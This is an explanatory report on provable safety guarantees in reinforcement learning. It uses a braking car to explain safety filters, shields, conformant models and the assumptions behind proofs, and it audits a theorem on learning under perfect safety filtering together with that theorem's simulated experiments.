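# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning when no high-fidelity model is available

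## What a safety guarantee for a learning agent claims

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The Go program AlphaGo made the technique famous, and engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare. In some of these fields, a bad decision can injure people. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) traces the discussion of risk in reinforcement learning back to at least the 1990s, and a large literature on safe reinforcement learning has appeared since. Most of the methods in it encourage safe behaviour through training, and a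 smaller number come with proofs. A proof always applies to a mathematical description of the system, so its value on a real machine depends on how the description relates to the machine.

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and a transition function T(s, u, s′), which gives the probability that action u in state s leads to state s′. (The letter u stands for an action because a will stand for deceleration.) A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and learning is the search for a policy that yields a high reward.

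The agent usually starts without knowing the transition function and learns what actions do by taking them, which researchers call exploration. Exploration is dangerous because an agent that has never braked too late has no data on what late braking leads to. In a video game, such a mistake only forces a restart. Designers can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even an agent that has stopped exploring and acts on its best knowledge may choose an unsafe action.

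### A car that must stop

For example, an agent might drive a car on a straight, level road with a stationary obstacle ahead. The car's state consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. The agent can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and full braking decelerates the car at a = 8 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m to stop, ignoring reaction time.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) supplies most of the vocabulary for such a case. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, here every state with d below zero. The safe set contains the states from which some policy can keep the system out of the failure set forever. It is smaller than the set of collision-free states, because a car that is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s has not yet hit it but can no longer avoid it. For the car, the safe set is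 the states with d ≥ v²/2a. Under full braking, d and v²/2a both shrink by v metres per second, so a car that starts braking with 3 m to spare stops 3 m from the obstacle and never leaves the safe set. Control engineers call a set with this property controlled-invariant, meaning that some policy can keep the system inside it forever.

A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. It relies on a fallback policy, a behaviour it can switch to that is known to be safe from the current state. The car's fallback is full braking. The filter lets the agent act freely while full braking would still stop the car in time, and at 20 m/s it must take over by the 25 m mark. Hsu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a robot that moves through an unmapped building. Their filter rejects any action after which the robot could no longer stop inside the space already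 known to be free. The filter must always keep the fallback available, even if it is never used.

When designers compute the filter from a finite, abstract model, they usually call it a shield. The computation works backwards from the failure states, repeatedly adding every state from which the environment can force the system into the growing set, whatever the agent does, until there are none left to add. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside it. Computation time grows in proportion to the size of the model, but a realistic model can be very large.

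### Soft, probabilistic and hard

Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by the level of safety they provide: soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees or hard guarantees. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the same three levels. Let c be the speed at which the car hits the obstacle, or zero if it does not hit it. The subscript k numbers the agent's decision steps.

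A soft constraint is something that training tries to respect. One version tolerates violations at a price, and another caps the average total over a run (E stands for the expected value):

cₖ ≤ εₖ, with a penalty for every εₖ above zero

E[c₀ + c₁ + … ] ≤ B

If B is 0.1 m/s, a policy that hits the obstacle at the full 20 m/s in one run out of 200 and avoids it in the rest satisfies the second formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes average-cost constraints as unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses because they hold only in expectation. Their one large advantage is that they need no model, since the agent learns about danger from experience. Krasowski and colleagues see much potential for such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage.

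A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that failure has at most a stated probability. The formula comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Brunke and colleagues bound the probability at each step, while Hsu and colleagues bound it over the whole future:

P(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p, for each step k

P(sₖ is outside the failure set for every k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A high probability of safety at each step can still leave a low probability of safety over a whole run. Suppose an agent decides ten times a second and each step is safe with probability 0.999. If the steps fail independently, the chance of getting through 100 seconds without a failure is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. An event with a fixed small chance at every step will happen sooner or later, so designers of probabilistic shields often limit the claim to a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

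A stated probability of safety also means little unless the reader knows whether it applies to a single step, a whole run, or the safest behaviour still available to the agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a small model with a risky action B and a requirement that the probability of failure stay below 0.1 over four steps. A policy meets the requirement if it takes B at most once. The kind of shield that the article favours checks, at each step, whether the agent could still meet the requirement from that point on. B passes this check because the agent could be careful afterwards. The same is true at the next step, so an agent that takes B every time passes every check and still breaks the requirement.

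A hard guarantee is a proof that the system never enters the failure set:

sₖ is outside the failure set for every k ≥ 0, under every disturbance that the model includes

In the notation of Brunke and colleagues, this is cₖ ≤ 0 at every step, or p = 1. Disturbances are anything the agent does not control, such as wind, brake wear or inaccuracy in the equations. Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees are adequate where uncertainty is high and the stakes are low, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are warier of such guarantees for driving, where a system that fails systematically in some situation may still look statistically safe because the situation is rare.

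Krasowski and colleagues reserve the phrase "provably safe" for hard guarantees that cover training as well as use. This report uses the broader term "certified safety" for any safety claim proved from stated assumptions, whether the claim rules out failure or bounds its probability. Uncertified safety rests on design, training or test results, without a proof.

### Why checking one step is enough

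A filter checks one action at a time, but a hard guarantee covers the whole drive. Proposition 1 of Krasowski and colleagues connects the two. They write φ(s, u) = 1 if the filter has verified action u in state s, and 0 otherwise. The filter verifies an action only if every state the action might lead to lies outside the failure set and has at least one verified action. A state that has a verified action counts as provably safe. Under the proposition, a system that starts in a provably safe state has a sequence of verified actions that keeps it out of the failure set until the end of the episode.

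The proof is an induction. The starting state has a verified action, by assumption. Suppose that the system has reached step k in a state with a verified action, and takes it. By the definition of φ, every state that can follow is outside the failure set and again has a verified action. So the same holds at step k + 1, and at every step after that. (If the episode has a last step, the final state only has to be outside the failure set.)

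The definition of a verified action refers to verified actions one step later, so the recursion has to end somewhere. For the car, it ends at standstill, because a stopped car that stays stopped will not hit a stationary obstacle. In general, designers either compute a controlled-invariant set in advance and check that the next state falls inside it, or predict the motion forward until the system reaches a terminal set that they know to be safe.

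Suppose the filter decides every 0.1 seconds while the car moves at 20 m/s, a speed from which full braking takes 25 m. At 30 m from the obstacle, the agent proposes to hold its speed. This would bring the car to 28 m, where it could still stop with 3 m to spare, so the filter allows the action. At 26 m the agent proposes the same action, which would bring the car to 24 m, too close to stop in time. The filter refuses and brakes, and the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle. The car could still stop from 26 m because the filter had checked, before allowing each earlier action, that braking would still work afterward.

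The proposition establishes that verified actions exist, but the filter makes the agent take them. The guarantee therefore does not cover a policy that learned alongside a filter once the filter is removed. The induction contains no physics. Tyres, road surface and brake temperature enter only through φ, which must never return 1 for an action that can lead to failure. The proof still holds if φ rejects safe actions, because the verified actions are still a subset of the safe ones. A filter that rejects many safe actions is conservative. It reduces performance, and in the extreme case it keeps the car stationary at the side of the road.

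### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate two claims that people often run together. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of a model m and of the material that went into it, x, such as test logs or training data. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of a real system w in its real environment e. An assumption, A, links the two pairs. With ⊨ for "satisfies", ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the relation is:

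(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

For the car, m is the pair of equations for distance and speed with a = 8 m/s², and x is the set of brake tests an engineer used to get that figure. Ĝ is the statement that d never falls below zero in those equations while the filter is on. The real system w is one car with its current tyres, e is the road it is on today, and G is the statement that this car does not hit the obstacle. A must include at least that full braking achieves 8 m/s² for this car on this road, that the obstacle stays where it is, and that the sensors report distance and speed correctly.

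Mathematics can establish only the first term. If a wet road limits braking to less than 8 m/s², A is false, and the car may still crash even though the proof is correct. Brunke and colleagues make the same point about the whole field, writing that safety guarantees derive only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. The implication also holds only if A is complete. If an engineer forgets to list brake fade, the stated assumption can be true and the proof correct, but the car's safety is not guaranteed. The survey by Li and colleagues addresses how often such conditions go unstated.

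G can be weaker than the word "safe" suggests. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers in practice often settle for legal or passive safety, which does not count an unavoidable collision caused by someone else as a violation. For example, a car that has stopped and is then struck from behind still meets this standard.

### The model that a proof needs

According to Krasowski and colleagues, provably safe reinforcement learning relies on a conformant model, one whose possible behaviours include every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. Where no such model is available, they call the approach "not applicable", which leaves only methods without this kind of proof. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) similarly write in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Bettina Könighofer, whose work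 on shielding was among the first to give formal guarantees for deep reinforcement learning, describes an accurate world model as the method's central assumption in the abstract of a talk at ECOOP (2026).

For a hard guarantee, the model must include everything the real system can do, even if that makes it less precise. A model that puts the car's full braking at exactly 8 m/s² has high fidelity if the car usually manages between 7.9 and 8.1, but it is not conformant, because on some days the car needs more than 25 m to stop. A crude model in which braking may be anything from 5 to 9 m/s² is conformant. A filter built on it plans for 5 m/s² and starts braking at 400/10 = 40 m, which is 15 m earlier than necessary when the car manages 8 m/s², but its guarantee holds. Krasowski and colleagues therefore allow the model behind a proof to be much simpler than the real system, as long as it errs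 on the side of including too much. Engineers can test conformance against recordings of the real system, within limits. Accuracy matters more for a probabilistic guarantee, because the model's probabilities have to be right or at least err in the cautious direction.

The model used in a safety proof differs from the simulator used to train an agent. Each time the agent acts, the simulator returns one sampled next state. It should be realistic enough for the learned behaviour to carry over, and it has to represent the task, including whatever earns reward. The model in a proof has to bound every next state that could occur, but it can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In the delivery-drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the safety model can omit the temperature and even the delivery address, although a training simulator would need the address. Similarly,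 ten million simulated stops with braking between 7 and 9 m/s² may produce an excellent driver, but they prove nothing about its safety on a road that allows braking of only 6 m/s².

The label "model-free" can be confusing because it means only that the learning algorithm does not use a model to improve its policy. The methods that Krasowski and colleagues review are all model-free in this sense, yet each has a model inside its safety filter. The same model can also serve both policy improvement and safety. The guarantee of Yun and colleagues requires either explicit equations of motion or a differentiable simulator, and if a simulator is used, they prove the guarantee only for the simulator.

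### Uncertified does not mean unsafe

If A fails, the formula of Li and colleagues doesn't imply that the agent will crash, or anything else about what it will do. The lack of a proof doesn't imply a crash either. In one experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent without a shield had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to collide with it. The agent collided many times in training, but it eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, which had never collided.

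Yun and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated vehicle along a path designed to leave its lane, so a safe policy cannot follow the whole path. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes. Policies trained with a heavy penalty for leaving the lane were safe in 100% of the episodes, though they had no proof of safety. With a light penalty, policies were safe in 1.8% of episodes. Two methods that train under an average-cost limit reached 30.0% and 64.2%.

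The heavily penalised policy was safe in every episode, but it drove timidly. Its typical sideways error was 1.11 m, against 0.53 m for the certified method that Yun and colleagues propose, which was also safe in every episode. A model-predictive shield, which is a filter from the certified family, was safe in only 97.8% of episodes under the test's step-by-step control, so the conditions of the proof still need to be checked even for methods in that family. The tests were run in simulation, using the same kind of equations as the proof. The certified method's perfect score therefore confirms that the code agrees with the proof, but does not show whether the equations hold for a real vehicle.

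There is no reason to expect an uncertified agent's next 10,000 episodes to resemble its last 10,000. The heavy and light penalties are two settings of the same method, and only testing showed which one was safe.

### Writing the assumptions down

Someone has to write A down, and in automated driving much of it goes into the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The usual definition, as given in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For the braking car, the conditions might be dry asphalt, a level road, speeds up to 20 m/s and stationary obstacles. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes such a description for AI systems in general,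 on the grounds that without one the people who deploy a system cannot tell under what constraints it stops behaving as intended.

Hsu and colleagues use the design domain to answer a common objection, that anyone who seeks rigorous guarantees is demanding absolute safety. They reply that a guarantee establishes the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failure, and that the bounds on disturbances in the model are part of the design domain. That seems right, but the difficulty then lies in the conditions. A driver or a camera can recognise dry asphalt, but the proof requires a deceleration of at least 8 m/s², which dry asphalt does not ensure if the tyres are worn or the car is heavily loaded. Inferring the deceleration from the road surface therefore takes a further assumption, which may appear in neither document.

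Experts usually write the list of operating conditions by hand, early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls this task challenging, even though several regulatory frameworks now depend on it, and proposes deriving the conditions from data instead. Nobody can list every situation on a road, so engineers need a rule for whatever the list leaves out. OpenODD, an industry format described in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), has a restrictive mode, which excludes anything not on the list, and a permissive mode, which includes it. The list for the braking car does not mention gravel, so in restrictive mode the guarantee does not cover gravel and the car should not drive there. In permissive mode the car may drive on gravel, and the engineer needs a proof, or at least a braking figure, for a surface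 that nobody considered.

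## The assumptions behind one theorem and its two safety filters

An assumption has to be written down before anyone can test it. To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) published between 2014 and 2024, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They counted a statement as an assumption only if it could be true of some system and some observation could show it to be false, which ruled out phrases like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". Because many assumptions are stated without the word "assume", they also looked for "under", "given", "subject to" and "provided that". A reader can look for the same words in a single paper and apply the same test.

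Li and colleagues then labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with several labels, giving 637 labels in total. Modelling assumptions received 53.8% of the labels. Most of these concern abstraction (35.5% of all labels), the mathematical form an analyst has chosen. For the braking car, the abstraction is that only distance and speed matter and that deceleration stays constant during a stop. Another 14.3% concern model validity, or whether the model matches the machine under the stated conditions, for instance whether full braking achieves 8 m/s² on dry asphalt. The rest of the modelling group, only about 4% of all labels, concerns neural networks, although learned components are now common in such systems. Sensing and perception together make up 8.5%.

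The low figure for sensing is a concern because a filter can act only on what the sensors report. Suppose the speedometer shows 19 m/s when the car is doing 20. The filter computes a stopping distance of 361/16, or about 22.6 m, and waits until the obstacle is that close to brake. The car needs 25 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. The counts are rough, since people assigned the labels by hand and may have put some sensing assumptions under the broad abstraction label. Others may have been cut to meet page limits. The survey therefore doesn't show whether engineers overlooked sensing or only left it out of their papers, but either way readers can't check what was assumed.

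### A theorem about perfect filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce the best achievable performance. Many researchers believe that a filter does reduce performance, because it limits what the agent can try and may interrupt it repeatedly. The paper lists its assumptions explicitly, which makes the result a good one to audit.

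Let Ω be the safe set, and let U(s) be the set of actions in state s after which the next state is certain to lie in Ω. A filter ψ takes the state and the agent's proposed action u, and returns the action that the system carries out. The filter is perfect if, for every s in Ω:

ψ(s, u) is in U(s), for every action u

ψ(s, u) = u, for every u in U(s)

A perfect filter never lets an unsafe action through and never changes a safe one. The braking car's filter is perfect if its figure for full braking is exact.

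Theorem 1 compares two problems. In the safety-critical problem, the agent must choose among policies that avoid the failure set with probability exactly 1. In the filtered problem, it may propose anything, but every action passes through ψ. The theorem has a part on safety, a part on convergence and a part on performance. The safety part is that the system stays in Ω throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries. According to the convergence part, an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. For the performance part, let J(s) be the expected total reward from state s, with later rewards discounted, and let J*(s) be the highest value that any safe policy achieves. If the agent learns a policy within ε of the best in the filtered problem, then that policy, run through the same filter,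 is safe and satisfies:

J(s) ≥ J*(s) − ε, for every s in Ω

The proof is short. Safety follows directly from the definition of ψ, because the system starts in Ω and no action that gets past the filter leads out of it. For convergence, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. A fixed environment behind a fixed filter is still a fixed environment, so an existing convergence proof goes through, along with whatever it requires about step sizes and exploration. Performance depends on the fact that, as u runs over all actions, ψ(s, u) runs over exactly the safe ones. With r for the reward and γ for the discount factor, this gives:

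max over all u of { r(s, ψ(s, u)) + γ E[J(s′)] } = max over u in U(s) of { r(s, u) + γ E[J(s′)] }

The left side is the best the agent can do from s in the filtered problem, and the right side is the best it can do with only safe actions. The sides are equal for every J, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

The convergence part of the theorem relies on an existing convergence proof for the learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues give the example of tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for every pair of state and action. Engineers who train large neural networks often have no such proof. The theorem also gives no upper bound on how long learning takes.

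### The assumptions one by one

Oh and colleagues assume that every training episode starts in Ω. A single episode that starts elsewhere violates this assumption, for example a test in which a driver hands over control at 20 m/s with 20 m left before the obstacle. No filter can guarantee safety from there, since a lemma in the paper shows that every fixed policy has some chance of failure from outside Ω. A car that always starts from standstill, clear of the obstacle, easily meets the assumption. Li and colleagues found that a notable share of the safety guarantees in their survey depends on starting conditions, and they warn that users may assume such a guarantee holds everywhere.

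The transition probabilities and rewards must also stay the same over time. (The rewards must be bounded too, which a designer can arrange by avoiding formulas like 1/d.) Rain changes the transition probabilities, and so do brakes that fade on a long descent. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of tasks, but this holds only while the transition probabilities and the failure set do not change. An engineer can sometimes satisfy the assumption by adding the changing quantity to the state. For example, if the state includes brake temperature, the transition probabilities no longer change as the brakes heat up. However, a larger state makes the filter harder to compute.

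The theorem is harder to extend to environments that include other people. If the obstacle is a cyclist who learns how the car behaves and adapts, the car's environment changes with the cyclist's strategy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Turning Safety into Competence*, a follow-up with three of the same authors. They write that the guarantee does not carry over directly to competitive settings, where each player's safety and success depend on the opponent. Their version of the theorem requires a filter that works against every action available to the opponent, and its conclusion about performance covers only games in which both players commit to safe manoeuvres.

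The theorem depends most on the assumption that a perfect filter exists. To build one, somebody has to know exactly where Ω ends, and therefore everything that can follow each action in each state, which amounts to having a very demanding model. Oh and colleagues call their approach model-free, but here too the label fits only the learning algorithm, not the filter. Hsu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the theorem, write that nobody can tractably obtain a perfect filter for most robots of practical interest.

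This assumption is false if the filter allows an unsafe action, in which case the safety claim fails, or if it blocks a safe one, in which case the system remains safe but the performance claim fails. For example, the conservative filter plans for braking of 5 m/s². If the car can always brake at 8 m/s², the agent can still learn the best policy that the filter allows, but a better safe policy exists.

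The list also contains some technical conditions, and the one that matters in practice is that Ω must not be empty. Suppose an engineer models the random error in the car's position at each step with a normal distribution, which has no largest value. A collision then has a nonzero probability from any distance. No action is certain to be safe, so Ω is empty and the theorem covers nothing. A guarantee with probability exactly 1 therefore needs disturbances with a hard limit, and someone has to justify that limit.

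The list omits the assumption that the true state s, which the filter takes as input, is available. Hsu and colleagues say the methods they review commonly assume reliable access to an accurate estimate of the state, and that this assumption is increasingly hard to meet on modern robots. The assumption is built into a Markov decision process, which may be one reason so few papers state it.

### A filter that estimates safety

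To try out the theorem, Oh and colleagues built two filters that a computer could run, one value-based and one rollout-based.

A value-based filter looks up a number for each state. Let g(s) be the distance to the nearest thing that the system must not touch, with negative values inside the failure set. The safety value V(s) is the smallest value that g will ever take from s onwards if the system does its best to stay safe and everything outside its control goes as badly as possible. It satisfies:

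V(s) = min{ g(s), max over u of ( min over s′ of V(s′) ) }

Here s′ is any state that can follow action u in state s. The safe set is the set of states where V is at least zero. For a car that can still stop, V is the gap that remains after full braking, d − v²/2a. At 20 m/s, the gap is 5 m if the obstacle is 30 m away and zero if it is 25 m away. The filter allows an action if V is at least zero in every state that might follow.

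A computer can solve this equation on a grid of states by working backwards from the failure set, as when computing a shield, but the grid grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, the braking car's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points, while six variables need 10¹². Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, as do Oh and colleagues. *MAGICS* (2024), which proposes a learned alternative, puts it at five or six. *ISAACS* (2022) describes a race-car simulator with five variables as already "at the boundary of computability".

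The simulated car that Oh and colleagues used has 40 numbers in its observations in one task and 72 in the other. Sixteen of the 40, and 48 of the 72, are readings from simulated lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. These readings are redundant because they follow from the car's position and the direction it faces. An engineer with the equations of motion and a map could use far fewer variables, but the benchmark provides no information about the dynamics. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate V from simulated driving.

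The approximation can be wrong in any state. If the network gives a positive value to a state from which the car can no longer stop in time, the filter lets the car enter it. Designers can add a margin by making the filter step in when the estimate falls below a threshold above zero. After trying several thresholds, Oh and colleagues settled on 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other. A margin helps a proof only if someone can show that the network's error stays smaller than the margin, and these researchers had no such bound. Hsu and colleagues write that filters built on learned values of this kind "come with no guarantees".

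### A filter that rehearses the stop

The rollout-based filter also uses a learned fallback policy, but it tests the policy before relying on it. For each action the agent proposes, the filter simulates that action followed by the fallback policy, over 100 steps. If the simulated car avoids every obstacle and comes to a stop, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, which is safe by the same induction as for the braking car.

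A poorly trained fallback makes this filter more conservative but not less safe, because a manoeuvre that fails in simulation only makes the filter refuse more actions. *ISAACS* calls a learned policy in this role an "untrusted oracle". In the experiment, the fallback was not trained to stop the car, but it had learned to slow down near obstacles or turn on the spot, and that was enough. Oh and colleagues counted a speed below 0.01 as a stop, after which the wheels receive no more torque. The proof therefore also assumes that a car moving that slowly will not roll into anything.

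The value-based filter relies on an estimate whose error nobody has bounded. The rollout-based filter instead checks whether a stop succeeds in simulation, but its proof still requires the simulation to match the car. According to Hsu and colleagues, the basic form of this method assumes a fully accurate model. If the model has bounded errors, the filter must track every state that could result, and all of them must end in the safe stop.

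Oh and colleagues took their rollout procedure from *Gameplay Filters*, in which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues built a filter for four-legged robots. Oh and colleagues do not name the simulator they used for their own rollouts. They write that the benchmark gives no information about the car's dynamics, but also that their filter is provably valid on the benchmark's tasks. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is that the rollouts ran in the benchmark's own simulator. If so, the filter had an exact model of the world it operated in, which nobody has for a car on a road.

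Even with an exact model, a rollout-based filter may not be perfect. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, explain that such filters judge safety by whether the backup manoeuvre would work, so they may intervene when the agent's own plan is safe. For example, if the road has a free second lane, an agent travelling at 20 m/s may still be able to steer around an obstacle 20 m away, but a filter that can only brake will have taken over at 25 m. The argument for safe learning still applies to such a filter, but the claim that the agent can do as well as the best safe policy does not, so Theorem 1 in full covers neither of the two filters in the experiment.

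### Results in the simulated car

The experiment used Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The simulated car has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, it drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall. Oh and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and compared the violations after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

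They compared the filters with two methods that have no filter. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) trains the agent under a limit on average cost, which is a soft constraint. For the other method, they used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and ended each episode at the first violation, so the agent lost all later reward. The filtered agents also learned with SAC.

With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations in either task with any seed. With the value-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than with CPO or SAC. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle. The rollout-based filter's lack of violations mainly confirms that the code matches the proof, as does the perfect score of the certified method that Yun and colleagues tested. The value-based result is encouraging but uncertified. It also makes the filter look slightly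 better than it is, because Oh and colleagues chose the thresholds for high reward and few violations, the same measures they then used to compare the methods.

These counts cover only the training of the driving policy. The safety policy behind the filters was trained separately for two million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal comparison allowed. Crashes during that training are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical car it could be the most dangerous stage. The theorem does not apply to this stage because the filter does not exist yet.

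The filtered agents performed as well as the others or better. On Goal, CPO earned much less reward within the training budget, though it caught up with longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with the highest reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed pushes an unfiltered car into the wall, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts. The results are good evidence that filters need not hurt learning, at least on two simple tasks. They are weaker evidence that the filtered policies are optimal, because the comparison is with other learned policies and nobody knows how much reward the best safe policy would earn.

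### Assumptions to look for

Li and colleagues ask researchers to report starting conditions, sensing limits, properties of neural networks and sources of randomness. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, adds that a running filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Both sources, together with the audit above, suggest the following questions for any guarantee.

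- From which starting states does the guarantee hold, and what happens to it if that set grows?
- Which model does the proof use, and how far can the real system depart from it? If the filter runs simulations, in which simulator?
- What can change after the engineer has finished the proof, such as weather, wear, load or the behaviour of other people? Each of these should be part of the state, within a stated bound or outside the operating conditions.
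- How wrong, late or incomplete can the sensor readings be? A useful answer contains numbers, such as at most k missing readings in any m in a row. At 20 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 2 m.
- Which components are neural networks, and does the proof survive if they perform badly?
- Does the filter always finish its calculation in time, and what does the machine do if it doesn't?
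- Can the machine carry out the fallback from every state in which the filter might need it, and is it safe to remain in the final state indefinitely?
- If the guarantee includes a probability, does the chance lie in the data that engineers happened to collect, in the run itself or in both?

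## What model error does to a proof

The safety proof for the braking car's filter assumes that full braking achieves 8 m/s², so at 20 m/s the filter leaves the agent in control until the obstacle is 25 m away. On a wet road that allows only 6 m/s², the proof is still valid but its premise is false, and the car needs 400/12 = 33.3 m to stop. Over 25 m of full braking, the square of its speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 6 × 25 = 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

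Even if the car brakes at 7.9 m/s², only about 1% less than the filter assumes, it hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s. Learning can make such errors matter more, because an agent rewarded for speed tends to brake as late as the filter allows. This repeatedly takes the car to the edge of the safe set, where there is no margin for model error.

An engineer can repair the proof by switching to the cruder model, which allows any braking from 5 to 9 m/s². The filter then takes over 15 m earlier, at 40 m, and the guarantee covers both roads. Other assumptions give other trade-offs, all from 20 m/s:

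| Lowest braking assumed | Filter takes over at | Road allowing 8 m/s² | Road allowing 6 m/s² | Ice allowing 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | stops at the obstacle | hits it at 10 m/s | hits it at 17.3 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | stops 15 m short | stops 6.7 m short | hits it at 15.5 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | stops 75 m short | stops 66.7 m short | stops at the obstacle |

The repaired filter still fails on ice. Its proof also has a premise about the brakes, only one that is true on more days.

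### Containment and accuracy

A hard guarantee only needs the model's bounds to contain the real system's behaviour. Making those bounds more accurate gives the learner more freedom, because the safety filter can step in later. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe the choice of bounds as a dilemma for the designer, since bounds that are too wide shrink the safe set and restrict the learner, but if they are too narrow, the guarantee may not apply to the real system.

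Their experiments show both sides. In the first, a quadrotor drone had to learn to move between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The safety analysis used a crude model that treated the drone as a single point moving up and down, and allowed for an unexplained acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The learning algorithm started with all its weights at zero, so it first let the drone fall. The safety controller took over with full thrust at the edge of the safe set, and kept doing so until the learner could fly. After about a minute the drone was roughly following its target heights, and it never hit the floor.

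In a later test, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor, widened the allowance to 2 m/s² and switched on a fan that the model did not include. With the in-flight check of the model turned off, the quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground. A closer fit to the data would not necessarily have helped. In another flight, the team replaced the crude bound with a tighter one fitted to the first ten seconds of data, but the measured disturbances kept approaching its limits, and the safe set computed from it was too large.

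A crude model is appealing in practice because it may spare engineers some work. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues count deriving, identifying and verifying high-fidelity models among the most time-consuming tasks in designing safety-critical controllers.

Containment alone is easy to achieve. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues mention an "agnostic" model in which the next state is d, where d can be any state. No observation can contradict this model, but it is useless. A collision may follow any action in any state, so a filter built on it can verify no action and the safe set is empty. All useful models lie between this one and a single exact prediction. For the braking car, lowering the assumed minimum deceleration from 5 m/s² towards zero moves the takeover point from 40 m towards infinity, and at zero the car is safe only if it is already stationary.

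### When the obstacle is another car

For a stationary obstacle only the low end of the interval matters. The high end, 9 m/s², comes into play when the obstacle is a car that may itself brake. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from researchers at Mobileye and Intel, includes a formula for this case. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the proof. Let v₁ and b₁ be the speed and braking of the car behind, v₂ and b₂ those of the car in front, ρ the response time and α the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds. The gap must be positive and satisfy:

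gap > v₁ρ + ½αρ² + (v₁ + αρ)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car still travels while stopping. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, each brakes at somewhere between 5 and 9 m/s², and the response is instant. The worst case is a rear car that brakes at 5 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 9 m/s², which requires a gap of 40 − 22.2 = 17.8 m. An engineer who tries to be cautious by assuming 5 m/s² for both cars gets a required gap of zero. Whether an assumption is conservative therefore depends on the particular harm being considered. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty*, in its 2022 analysis of safety-critical perception, likewise identifies underestimating friction as the dangerous error when the estimate concerns the car in front.

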